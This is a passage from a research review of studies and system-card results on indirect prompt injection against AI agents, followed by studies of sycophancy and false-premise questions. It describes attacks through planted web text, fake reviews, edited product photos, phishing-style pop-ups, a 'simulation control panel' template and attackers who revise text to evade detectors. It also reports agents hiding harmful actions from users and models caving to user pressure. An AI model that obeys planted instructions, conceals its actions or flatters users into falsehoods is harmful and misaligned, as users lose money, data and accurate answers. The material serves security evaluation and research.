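The results of the unrevised attacks would have misled a buyer choosing between the seven models. These attacks succeeded on between 5 and 41 of the 1,024 tasks, so all the models looked safe and differed by at most 36 tasks. Kimi K2 tied for second place on this measure but was the least resistant once the attacker could revise. Sonnet 5 ranked in the middle against unrevised attacks but was the most resistant to revised ones by a wide margin.

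The attacker was learning from its failures, since repetition alone doesn't explain the higher rates. If each attempt on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an independent 4% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about 28% of tasks after eight attempts. It actually succeeded on 78.91%.

Attacks on the stronger models succeeded much more often when the attacker only needed to alter the agent's answer than when the agent had to change something in the sandbox. With Sonnet 5, attacks altered the answer in 40.57% of tasks of the first kind but changed the sandbox in only 7.90% (23 tasks) of the second. Changing the sandbox usually takes a particular tool call, which probably gives the model another chance to notice the problem. For the four weakest models, attacks succeeded on more than 80% of tasks of either kind. Judging from the published percentages, about 700 tasks were of the first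 kind and 291 of the second, so the overall rates mostly reflect altered answers.

The models also shared weaknesses. The attacker succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks, although it targeted each model separately. It succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on roughly nine in ten of those it also succeeded against every other model. A company that switches from one of these models to another would therefore still be exposed to many of the attacks that work on Sonnet 5.

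### From a success rate to real risk

One successful run is enough to show that a weakness exists, but 64 failed attempts don't rule one out, since more attempts or a different attacker might succeed. Comparing models is more informative if they all faced the same tasks, attacker and number of attempts, though the ranking might change with a different attacker.

These rates don't measure how often attackers harm real users. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, every page contained an attack, the attacker could study the agent's whole run after each failure, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The targets were also models in a sandbox, without the extra filters and confirmation prompts of a finished product. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran a similar test in *AutoPI* and state that their figures don't estimate real-world risk. A real attacker rarely knows what the user has asked for, and each failed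 attempt could get the attacker caught.

Estimating harm also requires knowing how often agents encounter attacks suited to them, which sandbox experiments can't measure. If one page visit in 100,000 contained such an attack and 30% of these attacks worked, there would be three successful attacks per million visits. If one visit in 1,000 contained one, the same success rate would produce 300.

Attackers can realistically get such detailed feedback, because they can install the same agent themselves and practise on it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, assumes an attacker who can watch the traffic between their own copy of the agent and the model. The attacker then needs only an ordinary account to plant the finished text on a website. The researchers' system also chooses where on a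 site to put the text, by following the agent through a normal task and noting what it focuses on. It found 44 attacks across four web applications, including three in which text on one application led the agent to act on another.

AutoDojo's attacker has much less information. It learns only how many of its attempts succeed, which a thief could find out by counting the payments that arrive. It also has to write one text that works on many user requests, because it doesn't know which request the agent will handle.

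### Newer models

Recent experiments suggest that newer models still have this problem, though outside tests lag behind the companies' releases. In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Their attacker tries 132 ways to construct a planted instruction, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes, and reworks those that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded in all six classes and with more than 90% of the techniques. Haiku 5.5 was the most robust model they tested, but some revised attacks still succeeded against it.

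The researchers count techniques as well as successes because an attacker can succeed often by repeating one technique. In an earlier study they cite, a search that kept refining what already worked had a success rate of 45.5%, against 40.0% for one that kept trying new approaches, but it found only 24 distinct weaknesses, compared with 81. A developer who trained a model only on those 24 would leave most of the others open.

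Chen and colleagues also tested some newer models, but only with unrevised attacks and a looser definition of success. In one test, they asked each model whether a page contained an attack, and in another they had it do a task on the same page. They counted a model as following the attack if it took any step towards carrying out the planted instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 both recognised the attack and followed it on 15.83% of pages, Claude Fable 5.1 on 12.66% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74%, although unrevised attacks fully achieved their goal on only 2.05% of tasks in the main experiment. Much of that gap probably comes from the looser definition, though the sets of pages also differed. Neither paper tested Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra against an adaptive attacker, so these results don't show how well the three would resist one.

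The user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left the agent to decide. A user might name both the payee and the amount, ask the agent to pay a bill using the details it contains, or just tell it to follow the instructions in an email. Attacks were far more successful when the user named no action and let the content determine it. The agent's task is then to follow the email's instructions, and the model has little basis for telling a legitimate request from a planted one.

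### Shopping agents and who bears the harm

Most benchmarks count only harm to the agent's user. StakeBench, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Who Pays the Price?*, also counts harm to sellers and the shopping platform. It uses a working imitation of an online shop, where an attacker can post reviews and ratings or edit a seller's product details, but can't change the site's code. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to buy a particular product, reveal the user's address, cancel an order or post a biased review.

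The researchers applied 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, for 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four agents: NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 used indirect injection. In the rest, which served as a comparison, the attacker altered the user's own request.

The indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67 to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent. These rates look surprisingly high for fixed texts, compared with the unrevised attacks in BrowseSafe-Adapt. But the models are older, and the researchers had tried out a larger set of templates on other models and discarded many that were unrealistic or didn't run reliably. The attacks also fitted the setting. When the attacker's product was of the same type as the one the user wanted, 70.83% of attacks on Browser Use succeeded. The rate fell to 30.56% for a product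 of a different type and 5.56% for a goal unrelated to buying. Shapira and colleagues had used the same principle in 2025, planting comments that looked like helpful advice on the user's task. They reported success rates of 80 to 100% across nine kinds of harm.

Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's own task in fewer than one in five. Wang and colleagues call it "stealthy parasitism" when an attack succeeds and the user still gets what they asked for. A shopper who receives an acceptable product has no reason to suspect that a planted review led the agent to choose it. Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded more often, in 57 to 60% of runs, and disrupted the task about twice as often. Harm to the platform mostly accompanied harm to someone else. For instance, when an agent obeys a fake shop notice, it also weakens trust in the shop's real notices.

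The results depended on the combination of model and agent software. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 26.92 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only 0.86 points in Browser Use. A ranking of models in one agent may therefore not hold in another.

In a further test, one type of attack on Browser Use succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started directly at the planted text. In the runs from the home page, the agent sometimes failed before it reached the attack, so its mistakes hid some of its vulnerability, an effect WASP calls "security by incompetence".

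The study covers one imitation shop and two models that are no longer current. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time on whether an attack had succeeded. Errors in its judgments could shift individual success rates by several points, but they are too small to account for attacks that succeeded in around half of the runs.

### Pop-ups and images

Agents that work from screenshots can also be fooled by content that looks like a normal part of a website. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups over screenshots of ten sites, including Amazon and the BBC. The pop-ups looked like everyday requests to prove the visitor is human, sign in again or allow notifications. The button led to a fake login page, a page that asked for a permission, or a file download. Its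 destination was in the HTML but not in the image. This is closer to ordinary phishing than to the planted instructions in other experiments. Many people might click too, but the study had no human participants.

The researchers tested two agents, both running Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. They counted an attack as complete only if the agent requested the file, typed something into the fake login form or granted the permission. With no defence, this happened in 92.0% of runs for the first agent and 89.3% for the second. Because any text typed into the login form counted, the figures don't show how often an agent would give away a real password.

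These success rates were already so high that revising the pop-ups could raise them much only if a defense was blocking the attack. The screenshot detector SnapGuard had cut the success rate against the first agent to 24.3%, but the rate rose to 78.3% after the attacker used the detector's feedback to revise the pop-ups. Nearly all of SnapGuard's original alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, and the attacker was free to change the background.

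The revised pop-ups also worked on models that the attacker had never practised on. Averaged over the defences, they succeeded in 84 to 95% of runs against Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, so an attacker may not need access to the target. These models are also small, and stronger ones may resist better. The available figures for large commercial models are older. *SecureWebArena* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. On the benchmark's own measure, pop-ups scored 93 to 97% and indirect prompt injections 23 to 47%, with each figure based on only 30 tasks.

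An attacker may be able to sway an agent by altering a product photo, without using a pop-up. In a small StakeBench experiment, an agent chose between three packs of the same soft drink. The researchers added false promotional claims to the photo of the least popular pack and changed nothing else on the page. The agent then chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent still chose it 23.33% of the time.

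## What model developers measure and publish

Outside researchers usually get a model only after its release. The company that built it can test it earlier, and publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and safety tests. Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include results from tests using attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to find weaknesses in AI models.

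### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The researchers work for Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the companies therefore helped design a test of their own models. The competition website hid the models' names to keep participants from favouring or avoiding a particular company.

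The agent used tools such as email in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated web pages through screenshots in 8. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant could fill one slot in a message, file or page that the agent was about to read. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

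In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final answer gave the user no sign of this, which a language model judged. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate.

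Participants had more information than most real attackers, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange. But the concealment condition lowers the rates, because an attack that succeeds openly counts as a failure, even though an honest summary does little to help a user whose agent has already sent the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in only about half of those cases.

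The researchers then built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on every model that could accept them. Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of the attacks, and Qwen3 VL, an open model, followed 53%. Attacks that had worked on a strong model also worked widely on weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

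Gray Swan shares the attacks on each company's models with that company, which can then train against them. Old attacks therefore become a weaker test of later models, so Gray Swan runs new competitions to collect new ones.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) covers browsing, coding and computer use separately. For browsing, the company ran its models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on 129 simulated environments that it had kept out of training. Professional attackers supplied the planted text, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. A program checked whether the attack worked.

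The table gives results for models that reasoned in writing before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking. Auto mode is a setting that scans incoming text for planted instructions and blocks risky tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
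| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable overall than Opus 5, but it was about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was much harder to hijack than Mythos 5.

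Neither setup in the table matches Cowork with auto mode off. Cowork always scans incoming text, but Anthropic turned the scan off for the first two columns to measure the model alone. The risk to a user with auto mode off presumably lies between the two setups.

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, using 200 attempts per scenario. In coding without safeguards, Shade's success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5, though it still succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. In computer use, the rate fell from 7.14% to 0.54%, and all the successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

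### The September retest

Two months later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported coding results from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the scan for planted instructions, the new Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With the scan, it succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, but still at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this attacker far better equipped than a real one, because Gray Swan had optimised it on the same 40 scenarios. Even so, the low rate in July was partly due to the weaker attacker.

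The new Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and every successful attack went through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a filter that sends requests that could help with hacking to Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this doesn't prove that it would have resisted the others, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. In this test, a safeguard against misuse made the product as a whole easier to hijack, which is what matters to a user.

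Browsing results changed less. On a revised set of 110 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. One attempt against the older Fable 5 succeeded with auto mode on, after the filter had switched the session to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also corrected an error that Gray Swan had found in its earlier tests. Some runs that the earlier cards labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The corrected computer-use rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in July, although the September tests also included the switch to older models.

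Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's card also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents of a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gives one internal and one external result for indirect prompt injection. In the internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red planted instructions in outside content. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. The earlier figure was 96.23%, apparently for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

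OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, and a model may resist an attacker it was trained against better than a new one. For its tests with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for prompt injection. The company has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored too well on them for the results to be useful.

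The external result comes from Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks on Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use but has no separate score for browsing. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on but doesn't specify which safeguards.

Developers sometimes also report figures for direct injection, which can look much better than those for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, in which Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. More attacks succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra's launch gives no injection figures but describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than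 Sol.

### Why the same model has different scores

Anthropic's July card gives Sol 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, and OpenAI's September card gives it 27.0%. Both figures are for success within 15 attempts, but the companies used different sets of attacks.

| Card | Attacks | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 1,130 | Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Anthropic, September | 1,804 | Opus 5: 4.8%; Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
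| OpenAI, September | 1,810 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Opus 5 and Sol both did worse on the larger sets. On the same set of attacks, OpenAI cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds between Sol and Astra, but comparing Astra's score with Anthropic's score for Sol would suggest a cut of only a little over half.

The choice of attacks can also favour some models over others. Participants in a Gray Swan competition tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic's September card therefore leaves out models targeted in the competitions. Leaving them out also allowed the company to add 670 attacks and nine scenarios.

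Safeguards differ too. In July, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models through those companies' public services, which may have had some. By September, the Claude models had the hacking filter, which switches to an older model, but still had no protection aimed at prompt injection.

The two September sets are nearly the same size, and both draw on competitions from the first half of 2026, so comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Astra's 8.5% is more reasonable than comparing scores from July and September. Six extra attacks probably can't explain a gap that large, but the safeguards might explain some of it, so the exact ratio means little. Comparisons within one card are more reliable if the models ran with similar settings.

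### From one attempt to fifteen

A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's July card. If the attempts were independent and every scenario were equally difficult, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15} \approx 0.38,$$

or about 38%. The measured figure was 20.0%, roughly half as much.

The gap arises because successes cluster in some scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks can succeed in only 22% of scenarios, and that each attempt there has a 14% chance. Across all scenarios, the success rate per attempt is $0.22 \times 0.14$, or about 3.1%, which matches Sol's. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is

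$$0.22 \times \left[1-(1-0.14)^{15}\right] \approx 0.20.$$

This is very close to the measured 20.0%. Many of the 15 attempts are wasted on scenarios where nothing works or where an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

The same happens whenever scenarios differ in difficulty. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, let $n$ be the number of scenarios, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$. If attempts within each scenario are independent, then

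$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The left side is the average chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and the right side is the estimate from the average rate alone. When $k > 1$, the two sides are equal only if every scenario has the same $p_i$.

Successes are even more clustered in Anthropic's browser test. On Opus 5, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, so the simple formula predicts at least one success in about 31% of scenarios after ten attempts. Only 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%) had one. About 48 attempts succeeded in total, an average of more than four for each of those 11 scenarios.

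The average matters less to a company choosing an assistant than whether its own use resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios. In the illustration, an attacker who knew which scenarios were vulnerable would succeed within 15 attempts about 90% of the time. The company could not learn this from the rate per attempt or the rate after 15 attempts without a breakdown by scenario.

The formula also helps compare OpenAI's two results for Astra. If each query in the internal test counts as one attempt, a failure rate of 0.21% predicts at most about 3% after 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios were probably harder for Astra than those in OpenAI's internal test.

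### What other cards leave out

VentureBeat compared three companies' cards after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates for each kind of environment, for up to 200 attempts, and with and without safeguards. In computer use, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

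OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but did not break them down by environment or number of attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models but published no absolute attack success rates. A claim of relative improvement is hard to use, because a model can halve its failure rate and still fail often.

Since then, OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's practice by publishing its results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives a figure of 9.2% within 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's newer models, which is the best result in the card for any model from another company.

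### Whether browser injection is solved

After the Opus 5 card came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article also notes that this result requires auto mode, without which 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded.

The result is strong evidence that auto mode stops the kinds of attack in the test, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Successes cluster within scenarios, so the effective sample size is closer to the 129 scenarios than to the 1,290 attempts. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable enough for at least one of ten attempts to succeed, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, so the calculation can't cover situations that the company didn't think to include.

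The origin of the attacks matters more. According to the September card, Anthropic took the browser attacks from tests against Claude Opus 4.7 and applied them to newer models, so the attackers apparently could not study how Fable 5.1 or auto mode responded and revise their text. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Its earlier cards included a live contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 was still being prepared when the July card came out.

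In February, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, even without safeguards. By September, a better attacker was succeeding against the newer Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten. The zero for browsing with auto mode on came from one group of attackers, so it can't rule out a similar jump, though one may not happen.

Anthropic's other main caveat is that the high attack success rates in its coding and computer-use tests overstate how often an attack would work, because the tests let the attacker practise on the scenarios and try many times. The exception is an attacker who has rehearsed the attack on their own copy of the product.

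Companies also decide which tests to run, which safeguards to switch on and which results to publish. Gray Swan provides some check on these choices, as when it discovered the mislabelled runs, but it works with the companies and depends on them for access to some configurations. Independent tests can produce very different results. Among models tested without safeguards in Anthropic's July card, Sonnet 5 had the best browser result, with attacks succeeding in 9 of 129 scenarios. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about three in ten tasks, mostly by altering the model's answer.

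## How misleading questions produce false answers

Even without an attacker, an assistant can give a false answer because of how its user phrased the question. People misremember names, mix up events and repeat false claims they have heard. A question that includes such a mistake has a false premise, and a model that answers it as asked will often have to invent something. Four kinds of wording can lead to false answers: a false premise, an invented detail among true ones, a confident tone, and pressure after the model has already answered correctly.

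### False premises

Suppose a user asks when a certain treaty was signed, but no such treaty exists. To respond well, the model has to check whether the treaty exists, even though the user only asked for a date.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how much a question's wording matters. The study created 62,411 plausible names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When six open models were asked whether such a thing existed, they treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When they were asked what the name meant, the rate rose to 33.4%. The models could often identify a name as suspect, but were less likely to point this out when the question assumed the thing existed. All six models are small and now old, and their rates varied widely, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

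Models likely go along with the user for two reasons. They learn from text in which answers usually share the question's assumptions, and developers then train them to be helpful, which can reward agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Accepting the user's assumptions is usually correct, because most questions are sound.

Reasoning before answering helps models only a little with misleading questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) worded each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge as five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. Models that reasoned also took a neutral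 position less often, so their wrong answers sounded more certain.

The researchers then read 240 responses that supported false claims, and the reasoning behind them. In 57% of cases, the reasoning expressed doubt, yet the answer still supported the claim. They suggest that training a model to reach a single correct answer pushes it towards a confident conclusion, and that it has fewer ways to notice a mistake on factual questions than in mathematics. This is their interpretation of the transcripts, and they did not test it by changing the training. The models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced.

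### Invented details among true ones

An invented detail is harder to notice when the details around it are real and the user has asked about something else. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians checked the cases, and the researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

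The six models did so in 50 to 82% of cases. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word every time, brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the false details were usually the model's most probable continuation, not the result of a random choice. Names such as "neurostatin" probably make this easier because a model can build a plausible explanation from their familiar medical word parts.

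These rates are out of date for current products, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Every case also contained a fabrication, so the results can't show whether the cautionary instruction made the models doubt real tests and diseases too. Running the same cases on newer models wouldn't fix this.

A single hallucination rate also hides how serious the errors are. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, including 45 that named something that doesn't exist. They point out that the usual rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

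### Confident statements

A user who states a point confidently signals to the model that they consider it settled. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 prompts about health, finance and law. Each prompt began with "As we know", followed by a false statement and then a question. A model passed if a reader of its response would realise that the statement was false.

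GPT-5 passed 90.2% of the time, and Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, passed 73.3%. Many of the open models' failures were empty or garbled responses. After the researchers removed the affected prompts for every model, Qwen3-Next-80B rose to 94.7%, above GPT-5's 91.4%. The adjusted rates better measure whether a model notices false statements when it responds. The original rates are more useful to someone choosing a product, because an empty response doesn't help the user, even though it doesn't mislead them.

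Some of the failures were also fairly mild. One prompt began with a false statement about the cash-to-revenue ratio and then asked what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. All six models failed, but the question doesn't depend on the false statement, so a model could have answered it correctly without correcting the error. When the researchers checked individual facts in longer answers from one model, Qwen3-30B, the false opening made no significant difference to their accuracy.

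AdversaRiskQA used the same confident opening in every prompt, so its results can't show how much the tone contributed. Szelestey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which "As we know" misled small models more often than "I think" did. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested five wordings and found that agreement with false claims grew as the wording became stronger. With the strongest wording, models that reasoned first still left 37 to 70% of false claims unchallenged. But the two strongest wordings asked for an article or report supporting the claim, and a model that wrote one may have been following an instruction to argue a case. These figures therefore don't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the task.

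### Pressure after a correct answer

A user who disagrees with a correct answer can often get the model to change it. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, developed an audit of this called HAUNT, which uses a model's own statements against it:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels.
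2. It receives statements without their labels and judges whether each is true or false, or answers that it doesn't know.
3. In a new conversation, a simulated user mentions the false statements as if they were part of the story.

When asked directly in the second step, GPT-5 judged 98.9% of its own film statements correctly and Claude Opus 4 judged 93.4% correctly, excluding "don't know" answers. Yet Claude was the most resistant to falsehoods in the third step, while GPT-5 was only moderately resistant. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehoods nearly half the time, according to *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, an account from RIT, the university that led the work. A model that correctly judges a statement false when asked directly may therefore still accept it in conversation.

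A simpler test gave the paper its title. The researchers discussed each film with 12 models and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". They estimate that 11.6% of the films have such a reference. On average, the models confirmed such a reference in 40.87% of films, rising to 53.28% after the user insisted. GPT-5 went from 46.1% to 67.9%, and Claude Opus 4 from 7.8% to 9.2%. Opus 4's final figure is below the estimated 11.6%, so it must have failed to confirm some references that exist. A model can score well on resisting pressure partly because it rarely confirms what the user says, whether true or false.

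Models should sometimes give way, since users do catch real mistakes and a model that never backed down would be no better. But a user's insistence adds no evidence, and a model working from memory has little to set against it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found that even having a source often doesn't settle the matter. They gave open models passages containing the right answer. In some runs, the user also claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. This cut accuracy by 32.9 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron and 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with the same passages and no claim.

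The wrong answers that the user suggested in this experiment were ones each model had given earlier without any sources. The user was therefore pushing each model towards an error it was already inclined to make, and a random wrong answer might have had less effect. The two models also failed differently. When the pressure stopped gpt-oss from answering correctly, it more often declined to answer than repeated the user's mistake.

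All 12 models in the Hitler test have since been replaced, and Pagadala and colleagues' study of November 2026 covers only open models.

### How the assumption shapes the search

Search should let an assistant check what its user assumes, but the assumption often ends up in the query. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research showing that people also make this mistake. Those who suspected that caffeine was harmful tended to search for its health risks instead of its health effects. The search engine returned pages about risks, which seemed to confirm their suspicion.

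In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (October 2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues looked for this effect on the live web. They tested four assistants on 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had debunked. For each claim, they wrote some prompts as a fact-checker who wanted to verify it and others as a believer who wanted to confirm it. They then rated the websites that the assistants cited.

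| Assistant | Low-credibility sources, fact-checker | Low-credibility sources, believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |

The differences are small, and the margins of error overlap for every assistant, so the study is weak evidence that framing changes the sources. The topic mattered more. For GPT-4o, 4.55% of sources had low credibility on the war in Ukraine, compared with 1.26% on health. The products have also changed since the study.

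In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu found a much larger effect when they tested newer models on invented facts. Each question came with its own collection of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. The model could make up to eight tool calls to search the collection and open documents. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

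This polite request lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 43.5 points for the faster GPT-5.6 Luna, and 15.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5, so not all recent models have this weakness. They excluded the more capable Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

When the user's question included a wrong answer, documents supporting the right answer appeared in Sol's search results 41 percentage points less often, and in Luna's 55.5 points less often. In the 66 runs where Sol did open such a document, it never adopted the user's answer, so its problem was finding the evidence. Haiku found and opened these documents about as often as it did without the wrong suggestion, but still gave more wrong answers.

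The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether the GPT models looked for confirmation or just copied the user's words into the query. The user gets the same wrong answer either way, but the remedies might differ. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer helped both GPT models. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5, another open model, opened more opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate.

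The two studies can both be right. Vykopal and colleagues used well-known falsehoods, and searching for the exact wording of one tends to find articles debunking it. About 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. There are no such articles about a mistake a user has just made, such as naming the wrong author for an obscure report. For that kind of error, the results from the invented collections may be the better guide, although real search engines depend less on exact wording.

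### News questions in six languages

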